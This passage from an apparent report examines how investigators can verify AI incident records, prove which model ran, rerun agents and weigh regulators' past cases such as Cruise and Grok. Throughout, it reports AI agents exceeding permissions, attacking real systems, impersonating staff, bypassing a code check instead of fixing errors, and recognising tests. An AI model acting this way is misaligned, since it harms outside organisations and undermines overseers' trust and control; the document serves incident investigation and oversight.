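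The company should hand over fingerprints of the pool and of the records before the investigators choose their sample. Otherwise it could learn which items they had picked and then look for the missing ones, and the test would measure how well it can search on request.

Companies do not always publish enough for outsiders to estimate, even roughly, how complete their records are. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a firm that tests AI developers' models for security risks, uses phrases such as "vast majority" and "handful" without giving the counts. Outsiders would need to know how many test runs the firm had, how many it reviewed and how it chose which to review.

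### Records the developer does not control

Other people's records can expose both false entries and missing ones. Besides the clinic's chat and the cloud host's logs, investigators could ask for a network operator's records. These usually show only when two machines exchanged data and how much, because encryption hides the content. But even that could reveal a session the software company had left out.

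Operators of outside tools may have evidence of less obvious failures. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because a request limit stops it from looking up a customer's order history. The agent's log might contain only the poor advice, while the operator of the order system could find the refused requests.

Two records corroborate each other only if they have separate origins. If the clinic's copy of the chat is an email that the software company's system generated, any error in the company's log probably appears in the email too. Clocks differ between organisations, so investigators should line the records up by a distinctive event, such as the delete command, before treating a two-minute gap as suspicious.

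An incident in October 2026 shows what such a comparison could involve. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI progress, describes three events in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The events happened during an outside evaluation of whether a model behaves as intended, which involved a company called Trajectory Labs. Epoch reports that nobody accessed private data.

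Investigators can use Epoch's server logs as evidence of what reached its site, but the logs don't show what instructions the agents had or whether they planned anything they never tried. For that, investigators would need the evaluation transcripts. They could then check that every suspicious request in Epoch's logs has a matching tool call in the transcripts, and that every tool call aimed at Epoch has a matching request in the logs.

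A tool call without a matching request might be an attempt that failed before reaching the site, but it might also mean that Epoch's logs have a gap. A gap would matter a great deal for the finding about private data, because Epoch can rule out access only where it has records. The transcripts offer a separate check, since they should contain whatever the site sent back to the agents. A match between the logs and the transcripts would be much stronger evidence than agreement between the two organisations' published accounts, because the organisations may have talked to each other before publishing.

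Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident from public traces alone, even when the company that holds the internal records has not disclosed it. Two researchers found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki while searching the internet for signs of other out-of-control agents after the Hugging Face attack. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* reports that OpenAI had first learned of the activity weeks earlier and chosen not to tell the public. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also describes weeks of silence.

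Public traces are much less useful for identifying who was responsible. *Incident Investigations*, a page by Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, collects examples of agent activity on the public internet. An entry from October describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, and lists the model and operator as unknown. Another entry from the same day names several models whose agents tried to get past website restrictions, but does not establish that any succeeded. Transluce is right to leave these points open, because settling them would probably require records from the developers, the operators or the websites.

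Platforms can help verify records when agents use named accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the code-hosting platform GitHub confirmed that the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. This supports AISI's account of what the agents did on GitHub, but it cannot show whether AISI found everything they did elsewhere.

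### Proving which model was in use

A company can name the wrong model by mistake or on purpose, so investigators may want an attestation of which model was in use. The simplest version is a log entry containing a fingerprint of the model's weights, which investigators can compare with the fingerprint of a preserved copy. But a company could record the fingerprint of one model while running another.

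Special hardware can reduce this risk. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, though outsiders then have to trust the hardware. Provable inference removes the need for that trust by using mathematics to show that a particular model produces a particular reply. (Inference is the ordinary running of a trained model.) Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, in November. It works like this:

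1. The company publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The model generates a reply to a prompt.
3. A program called the prover turns the calculation into a proof that connects the committed weights, the prompt and the reply.
4. An outsider runs another program, the verifier, which accepts or rejects the proof without needing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that Meta has made public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proofs require more computation than the commitment, but their overhead has fallen quickly. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of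 LLMs* (2026) described full proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, confirming that it is the model's most probable next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check the random sampling that models commonly use to generate text. If someone cuts a reply short, the remainder still passes as a shorter reply. This is a serious gap for incident investigators, because the missing end could contain the harmful command.

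Solberg built a competing system, Sable, and so has a reason to emphasise these limits. But Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so other researchers can check the comparison.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
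| Cost compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a 1,024-token request | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

The overhead figures are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different models, hardware and baselines. Neither system yet suits an incident like the one at OpenAI. Sable covers more of each reply than FlashProve does, but unlike FlashProve, it would eventually expose a secret model's weights. Long transcripts are also a problem, because a million tokens is about 60 times the length of the longest text Solberg tested and nearly 1,000 times the length of FlashProve's 1,024-token test requests.

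Both systems also produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary AI servers use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the number of requests they process together. One different token can then change the rest of a reply. Sable's version and the ordinary model ranked the same token as most likely at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of text. Solberg accepts that a company would have to serve this version to its users, so Sable cannot simply certify old transcripts from a normal server.

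*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this problem by checking selected parts of the calculation and leaving the company's normal server unchanged, including its random choices. Song reports that an ordinary processor can check an 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds. This approach suits incident work better, although any spot check is more likely to catch the use of a completely different model than a change to a few steps of the calculation.

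Checks that need less computation could be enough when investigators only suspect that a company has swapped the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the company commits to the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen entries. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. The newer method is faster because it lacks the full cryptographic guarantee and relies on the assumption that a substituted calculation would look measurably different.

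Another method, Activation-DiFR, compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists it among its fellows' work. The method can distinguish a model from a more heavily compressed 4-bit version almost perfectly after only two output tokens. It would be good for catching a company that had quietly switched to a cheaper version, but it would not show whether a transcript was complete.

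Even a flawless proof shows only that the committed model gives a certain reply to a certain prompt. To establish that the exchange took place at 14:07 on 2 March, investigators would still need the clinic's copy of the chat or a timestamp. The proof also doesn't show that the database received the command, that the engineer's remark about a test copy was true, or that the company disclosed every other reply. It cannot explain why training produced a model that behaves this way.

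The software could contain mistakes too. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the system's slower reference verifier accepts only claims that the security theorem covers. A faster verifier, meant for daily use, agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them. Errors in the prover are less worrying for investigators, because a sound verifier should reject a false proof however the prover made it. Those errors could still leak secrets or stop an honest company from producing a valid proof.

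Developers may adopt these tools for reasons unrelated to incidents. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a document from the research group FAR.AI, suggests that developers and governments could want them as evidence that each side is keeping an agreement to slow AI development. If that demand funds the engineering, incident investigators would benefit too. Until then, it makes more sense to preserve the weights and full inputs of every run, and to request proofs only for the few replies in dispute.

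### Proof drills

All of these methods depend on records that the company kept before anyone asked for them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes testing in advance whether an organisation has such records. A regulator or auditor picks one recent case in which an AI system affected the outcome, and the organisation has to produce a file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The time limit would depend on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some uses.

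The file has four parts. For the deleted database, they might look like this:

- **What happened:** the clinic's request, the agent's reply and commands, and any action by staff, all with times.
- **The system in force:** the model version, its instructions and settings, and the approval of any important change.
- **What the agent relied on:** the information that shaped its decision and where it came from, including the engineer's remark about a test copy.
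- **Who was responsible:** the person in charge of reviewing the agent, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes.

The software company would probably fail. It has no record that anyone approved the agent's administrator rights, and its log starts after the engineer's session. A drill on an ordinary booking request in February could have exposed both problems before the clinic lost its data. Bouzoukas treats a failure as a reason for the organisation to fix its controls and retake the test, not as proof of wrongdoing. This is sensible because a company that expects punishment for every gap has more reason to improvise a file.

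The regulator should choose the case, without notice, because a company will choose one with good records. It should sometimes pick an older case than Bouzoukas suggests. Some logs expire within weeks, so a drill could succeed on last week's case but fail on one from two months ago. It also helps if the regulator already has a record from the other party, such as a customer's complaint with the original chat attached, so that it can check whether the company's file is accurate as well as orderly.

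A single success is weak evidence. If one randomly chosen case has a complete file, the same formula as before gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the share of cases without a complete file. Ten successes lower the bound to about 26%, and thirty lower it to just under 10%. Regular drills are therefore much more informative than a yearly demonstration, and they should take less work as the company learns to collect the records automatically.

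The format works better for decisions about individual people, such as Bouzoukas's example of an AI tool giving a customer complaint low priority, than for a large group of agents. No single transcript could explain the attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined. A drill for a developer should start with one suspicious action and require the company to find every other agent that contributed to it. OpenAI took several attempts over more than two weeks to assemble that evidence, so 72 hours would be a demanding limit. A developer that practised would at least learn in advance which records it could not connect.

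## How much access to the model do investigators need?

Investigators can often establish what an agent did from records alone. To find out why, they also need to run the same model many times in a copy of the original setting. To find out how the model acquired the behaviour, they need its training records and sometimes have to retrain it. Studying a model's internal computations has so far added less than rerunning it.

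### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three levels of access by what an investigator can obtain, whoever the investigator is.

With **black-box access**, an investigator can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. In the earlier example of the financial assistant, a regulator could pose as several hundred invented clients and count how often the assistant recommends the fraudulent product. That would show a harmful pattern and perhaps which questions trigger it. If the original model is gone, the regulator can train a substitute to imitate its recorded outputs, but there is no accepted way to calculate how far findings about the substitute apply to the original.

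**Grey-box access** adds records of the system around the model, such as prompts, logs, tool calls and the documents the assistant consulted. Investigators can use these to test causes outside the model. The firm in the example finds a suspicious document, but the document alone doesn't reproduce the steering. The firm's policy checks also ran as configured. These findings weaken two explanations without the firm examining the model itself.

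**White-box access** covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Investigators can compare the weights with those of an earlier version, or estimate which training examples contributed most to an answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results only as indicators of a cause, because in large models these techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. They also remind investigators to consider that the system may have caused harm while working as built, without being attacked.

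Investigators often have some of the access that belongs to one level while lacking access from a lower one. In August, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, which is excellent grey-box evidence, but they could not send the main model a single prompt, as an ordinary customer can with any public model. A report should therefore state the access behind each finding, as the financial firm's does, instead of giving one confidence level for the whole investigation.

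### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues first identify what might have caused an incident, then what evidence would help investigators check. They divide system factors into four kinds and contextual factors into three, and look for cognitive errors in how an agent observes, understands, decides and acts. The table gives an example of each and the evidence that would help to test whether it contributed to an incident.

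| Possible factor | Example | Evidence to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and feedback | Users reward agreeable answers over correct ones | Training records and earlier versions of the model |
| Learning method | An adjustment to one behaviour makes the model worse at other tasks | Training documentation and before-and-after tests |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A change in May 2025 led xAI's Grok to raise a political topic in unrelated chats | The prompt and its change history |
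| Scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | The code passes on only some of the error messages | The code and the tools' own logs |
| Task definition | The request is unclear or allows too little time | The full prompt and any limits on the run |
| Tools | The agent has more privileges than the task requires | Permissions, tool versions and error logs |
| Information | A web page contains hidden malicious instructions | Everything the agent retrieved |
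| Cognitive error | The agent misreads the request | Chain of thought, actions and reruns |

Investigators can examine most of these rows without access to the weights. A deployer that kept good records could examine the last five, and often the system prompt too. The framework also helps identify who can fix the problem. If malicious text on a web page hijacked an agent, the deployer could block the page, and the developer could improve how the system filters what it reads.

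The categories sometimes overlap. For example, the reward a developer uses in training is part of the system but also encodes a task. Ezell and colleagues accept this overlap because the aim is to find useful corrections. Their framework produces hypotheses that investigators still have to test.

### What METR asked for

METR published its list of what such testing requires on 28 July 2026, according to its *Updates* page. The list is titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The Decoder describes the main requests. Anthropic has since done much of this work on its own models, which gives some idea of what each request can produce.

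Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

METR's first request is to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. This access allows controlled reruns, but they can be slow. The Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and someone has to rebuild the original setting. The developer also has to keep the model usable, which OpenAI did not do with its prototype.

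METR also wants complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. With these, investigators don't have to rely on what a developer selects, but the volume can be enormous. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed, an omission it noticed only while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the wider search found nothing else as serious. The outside request had evidently improved Anthropic's search before METR's investigation began.

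Staff interviews require much less computing power. Engineers can explain what a test was meant to measure, why a setting changed, or whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Their answers can be wrong or self-serving, so investigators should check them against messages and logs written at the time. Confidentiality agreements can stop staff from answering, but Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents permits employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, whereas METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI.

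To learn whether training encouraged the behaviour, METR wants to search the training data with classifiers, AI models that label each item according to a written description. Investigators could then count how often an agent exceeded its permissions in training and how often it received a reward for doing so. Anthropic ran a similar search for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks probably did not reward the habit directly, and it could not identify a single root cause.

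For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation, which means retraining a model without some of its data. The interpretability company Goodfire did something similar with OLMo 2 7B, a small public model that had picked up a harmful behaviour during a late training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked the pairs by their estimated contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the stage. The behaviour became less common. This is good evidence of a cause because Goodfire changed the suspected cause directly, though a careful test would also include removing 30,000 random pairs for comparison.

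Goodfire could repeat a stage of OLMo's training without anyone's permission because OLMo's makers publish its intermediate versions. An outsider would need the developer's cooperation to do the same with a leading commercial model, and would pay far more for computing. Retraining a smaller model costs less, but the smaller model may not develop the same behavior.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes one only for the most serious incidents. Its May 2026 risk report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so fully investigating every case would be impractical. Investigators can publish the basic facts sooner if they start with a narrower investigation.

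### Separating four explanations

Suppose a property company asks an agent to complete the March expense report and gives it permission to read only the expenses folder. The agent opens the payroll system and copies figures from it. Investigators have four explanations to consider:

- **An ambiguous instruction:** the request included the words "use whatever you need".
- **An impossible task:** three receipts were missing from the folder, and the only record of those amounts was in payroll.
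- **A software fault:** the company's software wrongly listed payroll among the agent's permitted systems.
- **A learned habit:** training had made the model likely to exceed its permissions when it got stuck.

The investigators restore a copy of the files and software, run the same model 100 times, and then change one condition at a time. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent opened payroll | Access required |
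|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 40 of 100 | The same model, the full prompt, and copies of the files and tools |
| Instruction limits the agent to the expenses folder | 37 of 100 | The same, with permission to edit the prompt |
| Missing receipts restored | 3 of 100 | The same, with permission to edit the files |
| List of permitted systems corrected | 41 of 100 | The same, with permission to edit the company's software |

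The missing receipts clearly mattered. With 40 cases in 100 runs, the true rate is probably between about 31% and 50%, and with three in 100 it is probably between 1% and 9%. The clearer instruction had no detectable effect, but it may have had a small one. Investigators would need roughly 360 runs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%.

Investigators should also try several wordings, because a new sentence in the prompt can change more than its author intended. They should test some changes in combination too, because one cause can hide the effect of fixing another. For example, the clearer instruction might work well once the software stops listing payroll as permitted.

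None of this rules out that the model had learned to exceed its permissions when it couldn't complete a task. Another model might have stopped and reported the missing receipts. The investigators could give the model other impossible tasks and see whether it also exceeds its permissions in those. If it does so in a third of runs, while a version from before the last stage of training does so in 5%, that stage probably contributed. To find out how, they would have to search the data used in that stage and perhaps repeat the stage without the suspicious examples. The property company could arrange the tests on the current model if it was still available, but only the developer could provide the earlier version and the training data.

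The investigators would then have found that the missing receipts triggered the behaviour and that training made the model prone to it. The company could fix its folder, but other customers would remain exposed until the developer changed the model.

### What reruns have shown

Research on real models shows why investigators should take all four explanations seriously. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's motives, reviews ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool but disobeyed when the tool was corrupted. The behaviour disappeared when researchers added an instruction about what to do if the tool failed.

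The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent. One case study suggests that the two can be hard to distinguish. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to save a small change to some software, but a checking program blocked the change because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check without fixing the errors, which its instructions did not allow. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they asked it what someone else should do, it never advised leaving the errors in place. These results suggest that the model was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task.

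The researchers then let Kimi choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. It did not choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut, so they found no sign of a cover-up. They acknowledge that it may have been confused by the choice or suspected a test. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper which covers the Kimi case, recommends reading the chain of thought for hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the model's true motive, the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

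Without those experiments, investigators can overstate what they know about a model's beliefs, as Anthropic did with its own incidents. In July, the company reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, based mainly on what the models had written. It later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

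Unlike Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer limits on what the model may attack would therefore probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5, even though the two incidents looked similar from outside.

Anthropic's correction is also relevant to the Hugging Face investigation, because Wijk and colleagues inferred the prototype's motives from the same kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

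### Why a replay can fail, and what a rate means

To replay an incident, investigators need the right model and settings, the full message history, and a copy of the files as they were during the incident. Outside services are harder to restore. A website may have changed since the agent visited it, and investigators can't safely let an agent attack a real company again. They can have another AI model imitate the website's replies, but an unrealistic reply may change what the agent does next.

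A model may also treat a replay as a test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* found that, when prompted, models could still distinguish its alignment tests from real use. Anthropic met a related problem when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but neither rate is the chance that the model would attack a real organisation.

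Investigators also have to choose where a replay begins. Starting from the beginning tests the whole chain of events, but most runs may never reach the harmful action. Starting from a saved point just before the action is much faster, but the model's context then already includes its earlier decisions. The replay therefore measures how often the model takes the harmful action after those decisions, and gives little evidence of how often it would make them.

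Repeated runs matter because the model could have acted differently in the same situation. An internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems, realised they were real and stopped. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A single run can make a model look safer than it is, or make a rare failure look typical.

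Investigators need about 30,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000, by the same calculation as for the clinics' agent. That many runs is feasible for a short chat but hardly for a task that takes ten hours. For long tasks, investigators would usually have to start each run near the decisive action or make the trigger stronger. They should then report the changed conditions along with the failure rate.

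### What white-box access has added since 2024

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. With white-box access, auditors could search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal computations and retrain it. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and noted that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also said the results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, a claim that looks too strong now that models can sometimes recognise a test.

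The argument for giving investigators development records has held up well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The evidence for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is more mixed.

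Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, for *AuditBench*, and gave an AI auditor tools to find them. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, could help, but the auditor did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools may help even less in real incidents, because the researchers planted these behaviours through narrow training, which can leave unusually clear internal traces.

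Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their system found odd behaviours in ordinary transcripts and tried 5 to 15 prompt edits for each, measuring the effect of each edit over 30 responses. They then gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also take five readings of the target model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. Each of these agents had one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features.

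None of the tools improved the predictions. In one case, a tool correctly indicated that misleading names in some code had caused an error, but in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or were misleading. They usually described the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never described the connection between them.

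Most of these behaviours were simple, and the tools might do better on deliberate deception. The result is still notable because the team includes staff from Anthropic, which uses similar tools in its published safety assessments. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in Anthropic's assessments don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn by reading the transcript.

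Anthropic was similarly cautious in its incident investigation. Its interpretability work "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This evidence fits the results of the reruns but would not have been enough without them.

A common way to look for the cause of misbehaviour is to compare the internal features of two related models, one of which misbehaves, and find the largest differences. Researchers at OpenAI point out that those features need not cause the misbehaviour. They instead use attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active. The estimate assumes that the change in output is proportional to the change in the feature's activity, so it serves to choose which features to test further. Investigators with white-box access can then alter a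 feature directly and see whether the model acts differently.

After an incident, investigators can use interpretability methods without restoring the websites and tools the agent used. They can feed the original transcript through the model and read its activations, but they still need the weights in usable form.

### Protecting secrets without blocking the investigation

Developers object to deep access for several good reasons, but most of them are arguments for controlling how investigators work.

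Training data and chains of thought can reveal how a company built its model, so investigators can read them on the developer's premises and agree not to publish them. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to information that only certain staff may see.

Stolen weights are a more serious risk, because nobody can reliably recall a copy. But investigators rarely need their own copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give investigators a restricted interface for running the model, resuming it from a saved point, and reading or altering its activations. For especially sensitive work, the developer can put the interface in a secure room with no internet connection and no personal devices. Outside evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers, which is a good reason to leave the weights with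 the developer. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Transcripts can also contain private information about people not involved in the incident. If the clinics' database from the earlier example appeared in an agent's transcript, investigators would not need patients' names to understand the deletion. The company could replace each name with a consistent code and keep the original transcript sealed. Investigators could then compare a random sample of passages with the original on site to check that nobody had removed relevant evidence along with the names.

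The last objection is that investigators may have to run a dangerous model without its usual safeguards. This is a real concern, since all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A small group of vetted staff should run the replay on an isolated network, and someone should check the isolation before the model starts. The same precautions are needed when the developer's own staff run the replay.

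These controls have drawbacks for the investigation. If the developer operates the interface, it can see what the investigators suspect and could, by mistake or on purpose, supply the wrong model or run an incomplete search. Investigators can check for these problems by testing the interface on questions they already know the answer to. For instance, before searching millions of training records for cases where agents exceeded their permissions, they could add 50 invented cases to a copy of the data without telling the staff who run the search. If the search finds only 30 of them, it is probably missing many of the real cases too.

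## What have public bodies found when they checked for themselves?

Public bodies that checked automated systems themselves have found important omissions in what companies and other agencies reported. The best-documented cases mostly concern simpler systems than OpenAI's agents, but several ended in published findings or penalties, so readers can trace which evidence exposed the problem.

### The Cruise crash

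On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can legally inspect companies, demand reports and require answers to specific questions. In 2021 it used these powers to issue a standing order on crashes involving automated driving. The version in force in 2023 required companies to report certain crashes within a day of learning about them and to update the report on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement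 it signed with Cruise in September 2024, describes what the company supplied.

| Date in 2023 | What NHTSA received | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Video from before the crash until after it | Yes |
| 3 October, later the same day | One-day report | No |
| 11 October | Ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | Updated report | Yes |

NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports. NHTSA had strong evidence for this because Cruise had already sent it the full video. The order does not record when NHTSA's staff watched the video or noticed that the written account was incomplete.

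CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that California's regulators originally saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff also did not mention the dragging aloud. Even if that is what happened, the regulators should have insisted on receiving the file, so that they could replay it and compare it with what other agencies had.

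Losing its licence probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. California withdrew the company's permission to operate driverless cars, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million. A second California regulator fined the company $112,500, and the injured woman received a reported $8 million to $12 million from General Motors, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

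The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to improve its crash reporting and to send regular reports for two years on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all involving low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA accepted the company's statement that this review was reasonable and in good faith. NHTSA could have tested this more rigorously by picking some old crashes at random and comparing the videos with the reports.

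Because the form explicitly required an account of what happened after the crash, NHTSA could treat the missing sentence as a violation without proving that the omission had deceived anyone. California's AI law requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident from a developer, so officials would have a harder time showing that a report was legally deficient if it described an agent's break-in but left out what the agent did next.

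### Waymo's records

NHTSA has since investigated Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It opened one inquiry in October 2025, after a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then supplied evidence from its own buses. It had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five of them were in November, after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

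In December NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about these events, and the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Waymo did not control the bus footage, which made it a useful check on the repair. But the footage could not show how often Waymo's cars made the mistake, since the district had counted only the violations. Nineteen violations would be a failure rate of almost 10% if the cars had met 200 stopped buses, but about 0.1% if they had met 20,000. Investigators need Waymo's driving logs to find out how many stopped buses the cars met, and they can use the district's footage to check whether the logs include all the known violations.

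In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Investigators can check the car's speed against its sensor data. The figure for the human driver comes from a model, so they would have to examine the model's assumptions, such as how quickly a person would have noticed the child. They could rerun the model with faster and slower reaction times.

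### Grok and the order to keep evidence

In early January 2026, regulators in several countries responded to a surge of sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. Some were photographs of women and children that Grok had altered to make them appear undressed. The European Commission called the images unlawful. It already supervised X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that places special duties on very large online platforms.

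The Commission began by ordering X to keep all internal documents and data connected to Grok until the end of 2026, according to CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents* describes this as an extension of an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had "doubts about your compliance" and might need the documents later. VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports that X had also answered a request for information and that the Commission was evaluating the reply.

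Regnier said that the order did not mean the Commission had opened a new formal investigation. Being able to stop routine deletion before knowing whether anyone broke the law helps officials considerably after an AI incident. The EU AI Act gives no equivalent power over general-purpose models. But a retention order cannot recover messages that staff have already deleted, and the Commission would need another source to discover that X had disobeyed it.

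The order may also cover old versions of Grok and its filters, because it applies to data as well as documents. X restricted Grok's image tools during January, so investigators would need those versions to learn how easily people could make the images at the start of the year.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists the relevant duties as risk assessment, risk reduction and independent auditing.

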